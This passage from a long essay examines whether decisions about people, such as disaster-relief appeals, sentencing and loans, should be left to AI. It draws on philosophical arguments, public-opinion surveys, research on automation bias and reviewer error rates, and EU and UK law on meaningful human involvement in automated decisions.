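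Other philosophers deny that the gap exists. Daniel Tigard argued in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that the ordinary ways of holding people responsible are flexible enough to handle AI. For example, an agency that installs software it can't predict has chosen to take that risk, and the woman can blame it for that choice. Institutions can also fill a gap by assigning liability without fault, as many legal systems do when they make a dog's owner pay for a bite. Danaher later came to think that some gaps are welcome. If two patients need the only ventilator, either choice is terrible, and leaving it to a machine might spare a doctor years of guilt.

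Liability rules can get the woman her money, but she may still have no one to talk to. Max Parks (2025), in *A Philosophical Account of Shared Autonomy and Moral Agency in Human–AI Teams*, objects to decisions that leave "no recognizable human capable of apologizing, explaining, or repairing harm", even if they improve results overall. One of Parks's cases is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The car's software detected the pedestrian six seconds before impact but reclassified her several times, and Uber had designed it not to make an emergency stop unless the safety driver intervened. The driver wasn't paying enough attention. Investigators also criticised Uber's "inadequate safety culture", but prosecutors charged only the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The case is a better example of Danaher's worry about scapegoats than of a gap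 where no one is responsible.

Organisations can also have a technology take some action and then use the technology to avoid answering to anyone who demands an account. Rubel, Castro and Pham call this "agency laundering" in *Algorithms and Autonomy* (2021). One of their cases is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending from data such as criminal history, beliefs and job skills. The judge who sentenced Eric Loomis in Wisconsin ordered a report that included his COMPAS results, which are shown as bar charts. The company's short guide to reading them was "big bars, bad—little bars, good." A judge who merely pointed to a big bar would tell Loomis very little about why he was going to prison.

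In 2022 Tasioulas doubted that machine learning could give defendants reasons they would understand, because it works so differently from human reasoning. Language models now write such reasons fluently, so the question is now whether the stated reasons produced the decision. Ebrahimi Afrouzi, who defended AI judges against the role-reversal argument, argues in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024) that an AI judge's output rests on correlations and not on the rationale that a judgment requires. Human judges also sometimes reach a result by hunch and find the reasons afterwards, but a colleague can at least ask them whether they believe what they wrote, and a higher court can hold them to those reasons.

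The person who answers for a decision doesn't have to be the one who made it. Ministers answer for decisions that civil servants made without their knowledge, and occasionally resign over them. A person could answer for a program's decisions in the same way, as long as they have the power to reverse them and not just to read out the program's reasons.

The case for a human decider is stronger when a choice has no right answer. Atay Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, uses the philosopher Ruth Chang's work to describe someone choosing between careers in music and accountancy. Music offers more artistic pleasure and accountancy more security, and neither career seems better overall. They aren't exactly equal either, because if they were, an extra $500 a year in accountancy would settle the choice, and it doesn't. Since there is no correct answer for a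 machine to find, the person has to commit to one career, and in doing so becomes someone who puts art before security, or the reverse. Kozlovski thinks societies also face choices like this, such as whether to help the worst off or those who would benefit most.

The relief agency faced that choice when it set its goals, and since nobody can defend the result as simply correct, somebody has to take responsibility for it. The woman's appeal is different because the officer who hears it isn't deciding how his own life will go, and she has an interest in other officers treating her case the same way. Tasioulas also believes that many decisions lack a single best answer, so some of the variation between judges may be reasonable. But he accepts that this variation has to be balanced against the need to treat like cases alike.

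The indifferent official is answerable, because his superiors can demand his reasons, reprimand him or dismiss him. The machine gives better explanations and may correct a mistake faster, but it has nothing that a penalty could take away.

### Empathy

People who want an empathetic decision-maker may mean someone who detects what another person feels, someone who shows concern, or someone who is moved by the other person's feelings. Detecting feelings helps establish the facts. If the woman goes quiet when the conversation turns to her father, a good interviewer asks another question and may learn about the dialysis. Showing concern makes it easier for her to talk and to take in bad news. Machines can do both, and in some experiments people have rated AI-written replies as more empathetic than human ones.

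Empathy is therefore grounds for a principled objection only if a good decision requires someone to be moved. A good decision might require this because every set of rules leaves something out, and an officer who feels the woman's distress has a motive to look beyond the file and make an exception where the law allows one. But being moved can make decisions worse. In a 1995 experiment, Daniel Batson and colleagues told people about Sheri, a gravely ill girl on a waiting list, and let them move her up. Those asked to imagine her feelings were much more likely to do so, even though other children needed the help more or had waited longer. The flood victim's neighbours have good reason to want an officer who isn't moved by her alone. He could try to be moved by everyone in the queue, but few people can do that for two hundred families.

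The official fails this standard in every way. The machine detects and shows concern, but if it tells the woman it is sorry and feels nothing, she may think it has deceived her. Nurses at the end of a long shift also say kind things they don't feel, and patients rarely call it lying, though a nurse is at least capable of meaning them.

### Presence

In a feature on automated courts, The Nation (2026) argued that robot judges can't reproduce "the feeling of having your argument heard and listened to." This is a claim about feelings, so it can be tested and may be false. A different objection is that nobody has heard the person arguing the case, whatever she feels, and no test of feelings could refute that.

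One explanation of why that would matter is that an officer who gives her an hour of attention gives up an hour of a finite life, while a system that can talk to a million claimants at once gives up nothing.

The time and effort someone gives her are better understood as evidence that she mattered enough for them to put other things aside. If the effort itself were what mattered, an exhausted doctor's attention would be worth more than a rested one's, and an official who resented every minute would be the most generous. The official is also paid for his time. Treating the effort as evidence explains why the skimming official is offensive, since he had time to give and kept it. The machine had nothing to put aside, so she learns much less from its hour of questions about how much she matters to anyone, even if the questions are excellent.

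The ethics of care, a feminist tradition that starts from people's dependence on each other, puts less weight on what care demands of the carer. Parks borrows a four-part account of care from the political theorist Joan Tronto: noticing a need, taking responsibility for it, meeting it competently, and responding to how the person receives the help. An attentive machine seems able to do all of these except take responsibility. Parks doubts that machines really notice, because a self-driving car may register both a child and a rolling trash can as "dynamic obstacles". This objection is about how well machines perform, and current models can easily tell the two apart.

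Parks proposes that AI should act as a "care prosthesis", which extends a carer's attention without replacing the relationship. At the relief agency, software might prepare the file so that a caseworker has an hour to sit with the woman. The caseworker would be present in every sense that matters to this argument, even if someone or something else set the size of the grant.

### Skill

In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015), the philosopher of technology Shannon Vallor follows Aristotle in treating moral judgment as a skill people acquire through practice. If a society hands its judgments over to machines, its people may lose that skill, and with it the ability to tell whether the machines are judging well.

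Societies often lose skills without regret, and few people mind that most sailors can't navigate by the stars. Technology can also develop moral skills, as Vallor acknowledges. The more troubling objection is that if the machine makes fewer mistakes than officials do, some claimants will get wrong decisions so that officials can stay in practice.

Medicine already makes a tradeoff of this kind. Hospitals let trainee surgeons operate under supervision, because otherwise there would be no experienced surgeons in twenty years. Moral judgment also differs from navigation, because a navigator can check the result against the coastline, while only someone with moral judgment can check a moral judgment. But the comparison with surgeons only supports leaving people some of the cases, perhaps with the machine checking their work.

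Tasioulas offers a related reason, about the decision-maker's own good life. Living well consists largely in taking an active part in worthwhile pursuits, which a happiness drug in the water supply wouldn't provide even if it made everyone content. This is a good reason to care about how automation affects work, but it hardly justifies giving the flood victim a worse decision, because the purpose of her grant isn't to make the officer's work fulfilling.

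The official learns nothing from skimming files, so his presence doesn't preserve any skill. He might learn a lot from a machine that first prompted him for his own view and then gave him questions about it.

### Deciding, explaining and answering

The arguments call for people in different roles, and some of them depend on machines having no minds.

| Argument | What it asks a person to do | If AI systems have minds |
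|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Decide, when the decision appraises someone; otherwise hear them and explain | Fails for an AI that can see people as equals |
| Role reversal | Decide | Holds until the AI is subject to the same law |
| Answerability | Answer for the result, with power to reverse it; choose goals that have no right answer | Holds unless the AI has something to lose |
| Empathy | Decide, where the law leaves room for mercy | Fails for an AI that others' feelings can move |
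| Presence | Hear and explain | Weakens, though an AI that can talk to millions at once still gives up little |
| Skill | Decide a share of the cases | Holds |

There is not yet an agreed test for whether an AI system has a mind. A law based only on recognition or empathy would therefore depend on the premise that AI systems lack minds, which its supporters can't prove and which could later turn out to be false. Role reversal and answerability are safer grounds, because a legislature can find out whether an AI system can stand trial or lose its job.

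Proof that a machine had a mind would not be enough to qualify it as a judge. The indifferent official has a mind, and that did not help the woman. A conscious machine could be just as indifferent, or could understand human life so poorly that Weizenbaum's worry about judging on alien grounds would still apply.

Nearly all of these arguments apply to criminal sentencing, because it involves judging a person, leaves room for mercy and applies a law that also binds the judge. When a pension depends on a birth date, almost none of them do, and the pensioner mainly needs someone to answer for any error in the date and correct the record.

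## Where does the public draw the line?

Philosophers can identify which objections to automation would apply even to a perfect machine, but only a survey can show how many people hold them. Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School ran an unusually broad survey for *Performance or Principle*, an October 2025 working paper. They asked 2,357 US adults about 940 occupations, from clergy to file clerks, and collected 23,570 ratings.

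### Present AI and better AI

Each participant rated ten randomly chosen occupations. In *Morally Repugnant AI?* (2026), a seminar on the paper, Downes, Cranefield and Wu explain that the questions came in two rounds. Participants first said whether AI with its current capabilities should assist workers with the job's core tasks, and whether it should take over those tasks completely. They then answered again, imagining an AI that outperformed humans at the same tasks for much less money.

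Someone who opposes automating transportation planning in the first round but supports it in the second was objecting to the machine's performance. Someone who opposes automating the priesthood in both rounds probably objects on principle, though they may instead not accept the premise that a machine could outperform a priest. If they think a good priest has to believe in God, they may not be able to imagine such a machine.

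A majority supported automation in 30% of occupations with present AI, and in 58% with better and cheaper AI. Poznań University of Economics and Business' summary of the research, *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, puts support for AI as an aid at 94% to 96%, which left little room for growth.

The rise from 30% to 58% counts occupations, not people, so an occupation where support rises from 48% to 52% adds as much to the total as one where it rises from 10% to 90%. Each occupation also got only about 25 ratings, so the result for any single occupation is uncertain, although the overall rise is far too large to be chance. The second round changed the price along with the quality, so some participants may have changed their minds about automation because it was cheap.

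To identify the jobs that people consider off limits, Friis and Riley used a separate seven-item scale of moral repugnance. One item reads "No matter how advanced AI becomes, this job should remain off-limits to machines." Answers run from 1 to 7, and an occupation counts as off limits if the 95% confidence interval for its average lies entirely above the neutral 4. About 12% of occupations met that test. A blog post, *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), lists scores from both ends of the scale:

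| Job | Average score out of 7 |
|---|---|
| Priests and other clergy | 5.91 |
| Childcare staff | 5.86 |
| Couples and family therapists | 5.64 |
| Judges and hearing officers in government agencies | 5.62 |
| Athletes | 5.52 |
| Transport planners | 2.38 |
| Filing clerks | 2.17 |

Artists and funeral directors are off limits too. With so few ratings per job, the 12% depends partly on the size of the survey. If the ratings for a job typically differ from their average by 1.7 points, an average of 4.5 passes the test with 200 raters but not with 25. A larger survey would probably have moved some occupations from the undecided middle to the off-limits group, and others to the group where people find AI morally acceptable.

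The list includes the hearing officers who would decide an appeal like the flood victim's, which suggests that many Americans share the worry about machines judging people. But it also includes athletes, who don't make decisions about other people. People object to a robot sprinter because the point of a race is to watch humans run. A high repugnance score can therefore reflect different reasons, and only some of them support reserving decisions for people.

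People reject AI in some jobs even though it is capable of doing them. *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, calls this "moral friction" and gives school psychologists and fraud examiners as examples. For cashiers, people accept AI, but the technology is not yet capable enough.

### Five moral judgments

Occupations are broad categories. A judge's job, for example, includes scheduling hearings as well as sentencing people. Downes and colleagues asked academics and communications professionals what they do and don't use generative AI for, and found that people draw the line between tasks. One academic would use AI to get the key points for a lecture but wouldn't let it write the whole lecture, because "that wouldn't be my contribution."

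In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked 589 Americans about 100 uses of AI. Each person saw 12 of them and marked whether each use was risky, benefited someone, was dishonest, was unnatural, or reduced accountability. They then rated how acceptable each use was from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. Thanking an AI assistant and treating it with courtesy was rated highest, at 6.01, and letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons was rated lowest, at 1.31.

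The researchers then predicted each use's average rating from the five descriptions, using a formula fitted to the other 99 uses. The predictions accounted for 91.4% of the variation between uses. A formula with only risk and benefit accounted for 69.6%, so people weigh more than those two factors.

The 91.4% calls for caution because it concerns averages, which are much easier to predict than any one person's opinion. People may also tick every bad description on the list because they already dislike a use, in which case the ticks don't explain the dislike. To rule this out, Eriksson and colleagues gave equal weight to the perceptions of those who accepted a use and those who rejected it. On this stricter test, the five descriptions still explained 46.6%.

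For uses by organisations, such as employers, schools and governments, the formula was:

acceptability = 5.92 − 1.64 × risky + 1.05 × beneficial − 2.27 × dishonest − 2.62 × unnatural − 0.99 × less accountable

Each term in the formula is the share of people who ticked that description. Suppose 80% of people call an AI admissions officer risky, 40% see a benefit, 10% call it dishonest, 50% call it unnatural and 60% think it reduces accountability. The formula gives a score of 2.9. If the software improves until only 10% find it risky and 90% see a benefit, and the other shares stay the same, the score rises to 4.6, on the acceptable side of neutral. But if 90% considered the improved version unnatural, it would score only 3.5.

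These invented figures illustrate how people can refuse a use of AI partly because it performs poorly and partly on principle, so that better software would remove only some of their objection. They don't prove that better software would have this effect, because the formula describes correlations, and the correlation for benefit was too weak in this group of uses to rule out chance. Accountability mattered for organisational uses and hardly at all for personal ones. This fits the argument from answerability, since people need someone to blame more when an institution decides about them than when they ask a chatbot for a recipe.

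### Polls on care, courts, schools and hiring

In June 2026, the Pew Research Center polled 3,488 US adults about AI in medicine (Pasquini, *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, 2026). They were generally open to AI for tasks from scheduling to diagnosis, but wanted a human to review its work. Almost half (47%) expected AI to worsen the relationship between patients and doctors, while 10% expected AI to improve it.

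People are much warier of AI when the decision is about someone's freedom or job. In the US survey behind Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, only 34% would let AI assist with hiring decisions without making the final call, and only 26% would let it assist with parole. This seems to conflict with the near-universal support for AI as an aid that Friis and Riley found. The results probably differ because Friis and Riley asked about a job's core tasks in general, which for a personnel manager include a lot of paperwork, while the Rutgers survey asked about decisions that affect someone's future. Friis and Riley's figures are therefore poor evidence that the public consents to parole software.

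Most people want schools and employers to be open about using AI to evaluate people. In the Rutgers survey, 77% wanted schools to disclose when AI evaluates students, and 76% wanted employers to disclose when they use it on workers or applicants. Fewer than 6% disagreed with either.

YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 US adult citizens in the spring how much they trust AI for different purposes. They were almost evenly split on its ability to give accurate information, with 47% trusting it at least a fair amount and 45% trusting it little or not at all. Only 23% trusted it to make ethical decisions, while 64% didn't. So many Americans trust AI to get facts right but not to make moral choices.

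Most of this evidence is American, but Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026), in *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, analysed a 2024 survey of 29 countries. About half of adults were uncomfortable with a robot operating on them. People in Japan and South Korea were consistently more comfortable than others, but differences between countries explained only 5% to 7% of the variation in attitudes. The rest was between people in the same country. If people in the same country disagree this much about surgery, a right to opt out suits them better than a ban, because each patient can choose a human or a robot. An opt-out is harder to apply in court cases, where one side might want a human judge and the other a machine.

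### Do people mean it, and will they change their minds?

People sometimes reject uses of AI in surveys that they accept in life. Therapist is among the jobs they say should be off limits to AI, yet YouGov's *One in five American adults under 30* (2026) reports that a fifth of Americans aged 18 to 29 say they have had an ongoing personal friendship with a chatbot. Work that people want automated can also account for little actual AI use. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) found that the ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation made up 1.26% of usage of the chatbot Claude.

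Neither comparison proves that people were insincere. The young people with chatbot friends may be the ones who never objected, and the workers who wanted automation may not have had suitable tools. There is also evidence that moral objections guide behaviour. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, by de Mello and colleagues, found that most people don't oppose using AI, but that most of those who do would keep their view even if AI proved beneficial. According to *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026), a Marginal Revolution post on the paper, people who scored one standard deviation higher on moral opposition used AI 42% less, even where it would have helped them.

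For many decisions reserved for people, there is little behaviour to observe. Researchers can offer job applicants a choice between a human and an AI interviewer, but defendants don't choose their judge. Using AI for oneself is also different from agreeing that the state may use it on one's case. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 Americans who had used AI. Even for tasks in their own lives, many wanted AI to do much of the work while they kept the final say.

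People might accept AI more as they become familiar with it. Eriksson and colleagues found that people with more experience of a particular use tended to accept it more, even when an organisation had imposed it on them. But people who like AI are also more likely to seek it out, and acceptance has often fallen over time. In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) put the same questions to representative samples of Swiss adults in early 2022 and in summer 2023, before and after the launch of ChatGPT. The share who found AI "not acceptable at all" in various decisions rose from 23% to 30%, and the share who wanted only humans to decide rose from 18% to 26%. Ipsos' *AI Monitor 2026* found that people in 17 of 28 countries were less likely than a year earlier to think that AI brings more benefits than drawbacks.

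AI improved greatly over these years, so Friis and Riley's results might suggest that acceptance should have risen. But their participants imagined only a better machine, whereas real improvements come with news of layoffs, fakes and cheating, and people may not notice that the machines have become more capable. In June 2026, 56% of American workers still told YouGov that AI definitely or probably could not do other people's jobs as well. Objections about performance fade when people believe the machine performs well, which may happen years after it starts to.

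### When refusal is itself a reason

Even a sincere and stable majority can be wrong. Michael Inzlicht, who worked on the moralization research, warns that convictions which ignore consequences "can easily lead one astray", and mentions the majorities in many populations that have condemned homosexuality. Basing rules on repugnance would also favour some workers over others. A rule based on Friis and Riley's scores would protect therapists from automation but not cashiers. They found that the jobs the public resists automating tend to pay more and employ disproportionately many White people and women.

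Some decisions need public acceptance to work. A diagnosis can be correct whatever the patient thinks of the software that made it, but a court ruling also has to end a dispute. If the losing side doesn't accept the judge's authority, the dispute may continue by other means. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) treats public perceptions as a critical factor in the legitimacy of government AI. For decisions like these, public opposition is a reason not to automate, however accurate the machine is. That reason would disappear if people changed their minds, so it supports a rule that lawmakers review from time to time.

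Public acceptance has a bad record as a test of who may judge. Many white Americans under segregation would have refused to accept a Black judge, but that didn't justify keeping Black lawyers off the bench. Excluding those lawyers wronged them. A program probably isn't wronged by being excluded, but a defendant could be, if he stays in jail because a human judge misread the risk when a better machine would have let him go. Public refusal therefore has to be weighed against the harm it does to the people whose cases are being decided. Polls are a poor guide to what those people would accept, since few of the adults who answer questions about parole will ever face a parole board, and national surveys usually leave out prisoners.

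## When does AI support become replacement?

Many people who accept AI as an aid still want a person to have the final say. This protects those affected only if that person is able to change the result. An organisation can have an official sign off on decisions but arrange her work so that she never changes one. She is then *rubber-stamping*, which means approving a machine's output without examining it. *Meaningful human involvement* requires a person with the time, information, competence and authority to reach a different result. Without such involvement, the official loses her real say in the decision, and the person whose case it is often does too. Both losses are forms of *disenfranchisement*.

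### A thousand decisions a day

Suppose a system drafts 1,000 benefit decisions a day and gets 50 of them wrong. One reviewer has six hours to check them, or about 22 seconds each. At that speed she catches ten of the 50 wrong drafts (20%) but wrongly reverses 19 of the 950 correct ones (2%). That leaves 40 + 19 = 59 wrong decisions, nine more than if nobody had reviewed the drafts.

To help at all, she has to catch more errors than she introduces. Here that means more than 19 of the 50, or 38%. In general, let *e* be the share of drafts that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong drafts she catches, and *r* the share of correct drafts she wrongly reverses. Review reduces the number of errors only if

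c × e > r × (1 − e)

A reviewer helps only if she corrects more errors than she introduces, and this gets harder as the system improves. A software upgrade can therefore make a useful reviewer harmful even if she works the same way as before. If the system's error rate falls from 5% to 1%, 1,000 drafts will include 10 wrong ones and 990 correct ones. If she reverses 2% of the correct drafts, she adds about 20 errors, so she does more harm than good even if she catches all 10 wrong ones.

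The count gives every error equal weight, but an agency might consider some errors worse than others. If the ten errors she catches are wrongful refusals and the 19 she adds are small overpayments, 59 errors may be better than 50.

She would do better with more time on fewer cases. Suppose the system flags the 100 drafts it is least confident about, and these include 30 of the 50 errors. She now has more than three and a half minutes for each. If she catches 60% of the wrong drafts she sees and still wrongly reverses 2% of the correct ones, about 33 errors remain. She never sees 20 of those because the system was too confident about them to flag them.

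Flagging has a cost of its own, which Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, examine under UK law. They measure a model's uncertainty by its entropy. For a yes-or-no prediction with probability *p*, this is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy is 1 when the model gives a 50% chance, 0.47 when it gives 90%, and 0 when it is certain. An organisation that set the threshold at 0.8 would flag every prediction between about 24% and 76%. It could then withhold those predictions and leave a person to decide unaided, or show them with a yellow warning.

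In one of Sargeant and colleagues' examples, a lender's software makes uncertain predictions more often for people from groups with thin credit histories. Withholding those predictions would send more of these people to loan officers, who are slower and less consistent than the software. Sargeant and colleagues think this disadvantage could be unlawful discrimination. They prefer the yellow warning on legal grounds, though they are unsure whether it leads to better decisions.

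### How a reviewer stops deciding

More time doesn't help a reviewer who trusts the machine over what she sees herself. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong, and to overlook whatever the machine doesn't report. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick demonstrated this with a simulated flight task in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). People who watched the gauges without help responded correctly to 97% of certain events, compared with 59% for people whose automated aid didn't report those events, even though their gauges were accurate.

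Training doesn't reliably prevent people from following bad AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial in which 44 doctors who had taken a course on using AI diagnosed written cases with a chatbot's advice. Doctors who got sound advice scored 85%, while those whose advice contained planted errors in half the cases scored 73%.

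Explaining a machine's advice or improving its quality can make automation bias worse. Sargeant and colleagues note that several studies have found people accept a recommendation more readily when it comes with an explanation, whether or not the recommendation is right. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave 181 recruiters algorithms of different quality. Recruiters with the better algorithm put in less effort and judged applications less accurately than those with the worse one.

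A finished draft also makes agreeing less work than disagreeing. The reviewer can agree with one click, but to disagree she has to reconstruct the case, write her own reasons and perhaps defend them to a manager. According to documents that the campaign group Privacy International obtained in 2024, officials using a UK Home Office tool that recommends action in immigration cases had to write an explanation if they rejected a recommendation but not if they accepted it. An agency has good reason to ask why its staff override the software, but asking only then makes disagreeing more work, which gives tired officials a reason to agree. It could instead ask for reasons in a random sample of all cases, or have officials record their own view before they see the draft. Berger and colleagues found that separate judgments beat ordinary AI advice, which supports the second idea.

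People may also follow a computer's advice to reduce their own responsibility, as the Council of Europe study *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* mentions. They have some reason to, because an official who follows bad advice can partly blame the software, its maker or the manager who bought it, but has no one else to blame after overriding good advice. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked American adults to judge a hypothetical lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. The radiologist's mistake was the same in both versions, but 50% of participants sided with the patient when an AI system had also missed the bleed, compared with 73% when the AI had detected it and the radiologist had disagreed.

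From 2014, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles based on a short questionnaire. The profile determined what help they could get. Staff were free to change it, but did so in only about 0.6% of cases. Observers put this down to lack of time, fear of supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective. The low figure alone doesn't prove rubber-stamping, because perfect reviewers would also have changed only 0.6% of profiles if the rest were correct. But it is hard to believe that a short questionnaire sorted 99.4% of unemployed people correctly.

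After a few years of working with AI, a reviewer may lose the ability to disagree with it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish endoscopy centres before and after they introduced AI that highlights suspicious growths. In colonoscopies performed without the AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28% to 22%. This was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have changed as well. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin ran a randomised experiment with 52 programmers learning to use an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a test afterwards, against 67% for the rest, and the gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. People who oversee AI also have to find errors, though results for programmers may not hold for caseworkers.

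These pressures all act on cases that reach the reviewer, but screening removes others before she sees them. Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, gives the example of content moderators on social networks. Software flags posts that look suspicious, then decides which to delete at once and which to pass to a person. Even a careful moderator has no influence over the posts she isn't shown. The flood victim at place 212 is in the same position as one of those posts, however carefully an officer judges the families ahead of her.

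### Does the person improve the result?

If reviewers have these weaknesses, adding one to a good machine should often make decisions worse, and on average it does. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, and compared each human-AI combination with whichever of the two did better alone. The combinations did worse by 0.23 standard deviations on average, a fairly small loss.

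Human-AI combinations usually beat the human alone, but they fell short of whichever did better alone, the human or the AI. People often misreport this finding. The marketing site Martech Zone, for example, says the combinations did worse "than either working alone".

Whether people and AI did better together depended heavily on which was better alone. In one experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. The type of task mattered too. Combinations tended to lose accuracy when the task was to make a decision, which is what most laws on human oversight are about, and did better when it was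 to create something.

Almost all these experiments predate current language models, which outperform people at many more tasks, so cases like the hotel reviews are probably more common today than cases like the birds. But participants in such experiments usually see the same material as the machine, whereas a caseworker who has been to the flooded house knows things that aren't in the file.

Studies of real overrides suggest that human knowledge an algorithm lacks matters a great deal. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations. When they did, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the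 algorithm didn't have, and to overreact less to striking events.

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child welfare hotline use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. For a while, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. They could compare the score with the caller's account and the family's records.

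Judges can also ignore a tool. Kentucky made risk scores mandatory in bail decisions in 2011. Megan Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that the law changed releases only slightly, and that this effect faded as judges returned to their old habits. The tool had not replaced the judges, but that doesn't mean they decided well.

Overseers may be no more reliable at catching discrimination than at ensuring accuracy. In *The impact of human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one designed to be fair. This isn't very surprising, because discrimination is a pattern across many cases and a reviewer looks at one at a time. An auditor with a spreadsheet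 of all the decisions is much better placed to find it.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do the supervising the policies expect. He thinks the policies do harm because they make faulty systems look safe and let agencies and vendors shift blame to front-line staff. He would require an agency to show, before it adopts a system, that an algorithm suits the decision and that the planned oversight works in practice. The public could then review the agency's case. Adams-Prassl shares Green's doubts about human oversight.

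Green's proposal is better supported than his pessimism about people. The hotline staff and the best bail judges did add something, and an agency could find out whether its own reviewers do. Clyde makes the stronger claim that an agency with enough people to review every decision properly wouldn't need the automation. That would be true if checking a decision took as long as making it, but checking is often faster. A caseworker who gets an organised file with the key documents marked may need fifteen minutes for a case that used to take two hours. That is still about forty times as long as the reviewer with 1,000 drafts has for each one.

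### What the law counts as a human decision

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions "based solely on automated processing". Read literally, it doesn't cover a decision that an employee approves with one click, and Clyde complains that a company can avoid it simply by setting up a review department. The EU's data protection authorities rejected the literal reading in guidelines they adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. Under the guidelines, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. Oversight has to be more than a "token gesture", and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

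The EU's Court of Justice went further on 7 December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor credit score. SCHUFA said that it had only produced a number and the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody would owe the applicant an explanation, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA could say it hadn't made the decision. The court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it, the reading Djeffal had considered so important.

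Under the ruling, the score's influence matters more than whether an employee handled the file. It is less clear how strong that influence has to be. In SCHUFA's case, the German court had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time. By the same reasoning, the relief agency's ranking seems to be a decision about the woman ranked 212th, although no court has had to decide that question.

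Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. Organisations may now generally automate significant decisions that don't involve sensitive data, such as health records, as long as they inform the people affected and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. So in most cases, a UK organisation whose staff rubber-stamp a decision must provide these safeguards, whereas under the EU rule the decision may be unlawful.

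The EU may be moving in the same direction. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. It would have replaced the *right* not to be subject to a solely automated decision, set out in Article 22 of the GDPR, with a statement that such decisions are allowed under certain conditions. Member states resisted. In March 2026 EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed a Council text that appeared to have dropped the changes to the article's structure (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026).

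A later draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (22 June 2026), keeps the wording about a right but adopts another of the Commission's ideas. The GDPR already allows automated decisions that are "necessary" for a contract. Under the June draft, a company could automate such a decision even if a human could also make it. This would rule out the argument that automating a loan decision is never necessary because a bank clerk could make it. For contracts, the customer's protection would consist largely of the right to contest the decision after the machine has made it.

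None of this is law yet. The member states have agreed on a position, but Parliament has not and still has more than 1,000 amendments to consider, according to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026). *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Parliament should have a position in February. Until the two sides agree, the 2016 version of Article 22 applies, as the court interpreted it in the SCHUFA case.

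### A test in two halves

The guidelines, the ruling and the UK Act all leave it to each organisation to work out whether its reviewers are really deciding. It can start by looking at the person who is supposed to decide.

| The decider | What to ask |
|---|---|
| Time | How long does a careful decision take, and how long does she get? |
| Information | Does she see the original file, and can she look at cases the software screened out? |
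| Competence | Could she decide the case without the draft, and does she still regularly do so? |
| Authority | Can she change the result without asking permission, missing her targets or doing paperwork that agreement doesn't require? |
| Observed rate of departure | How often does she change the result, and how often is she right to? |

Failing any of the first four means the software is in practice making at least some of the decisions. The last is a check on the others, because an organisation can write a procedure that satisfies all four on paper. If a reviewer has approved 10,000 drafts in a row, the written procedure hardly matters, unless the system really is that good.

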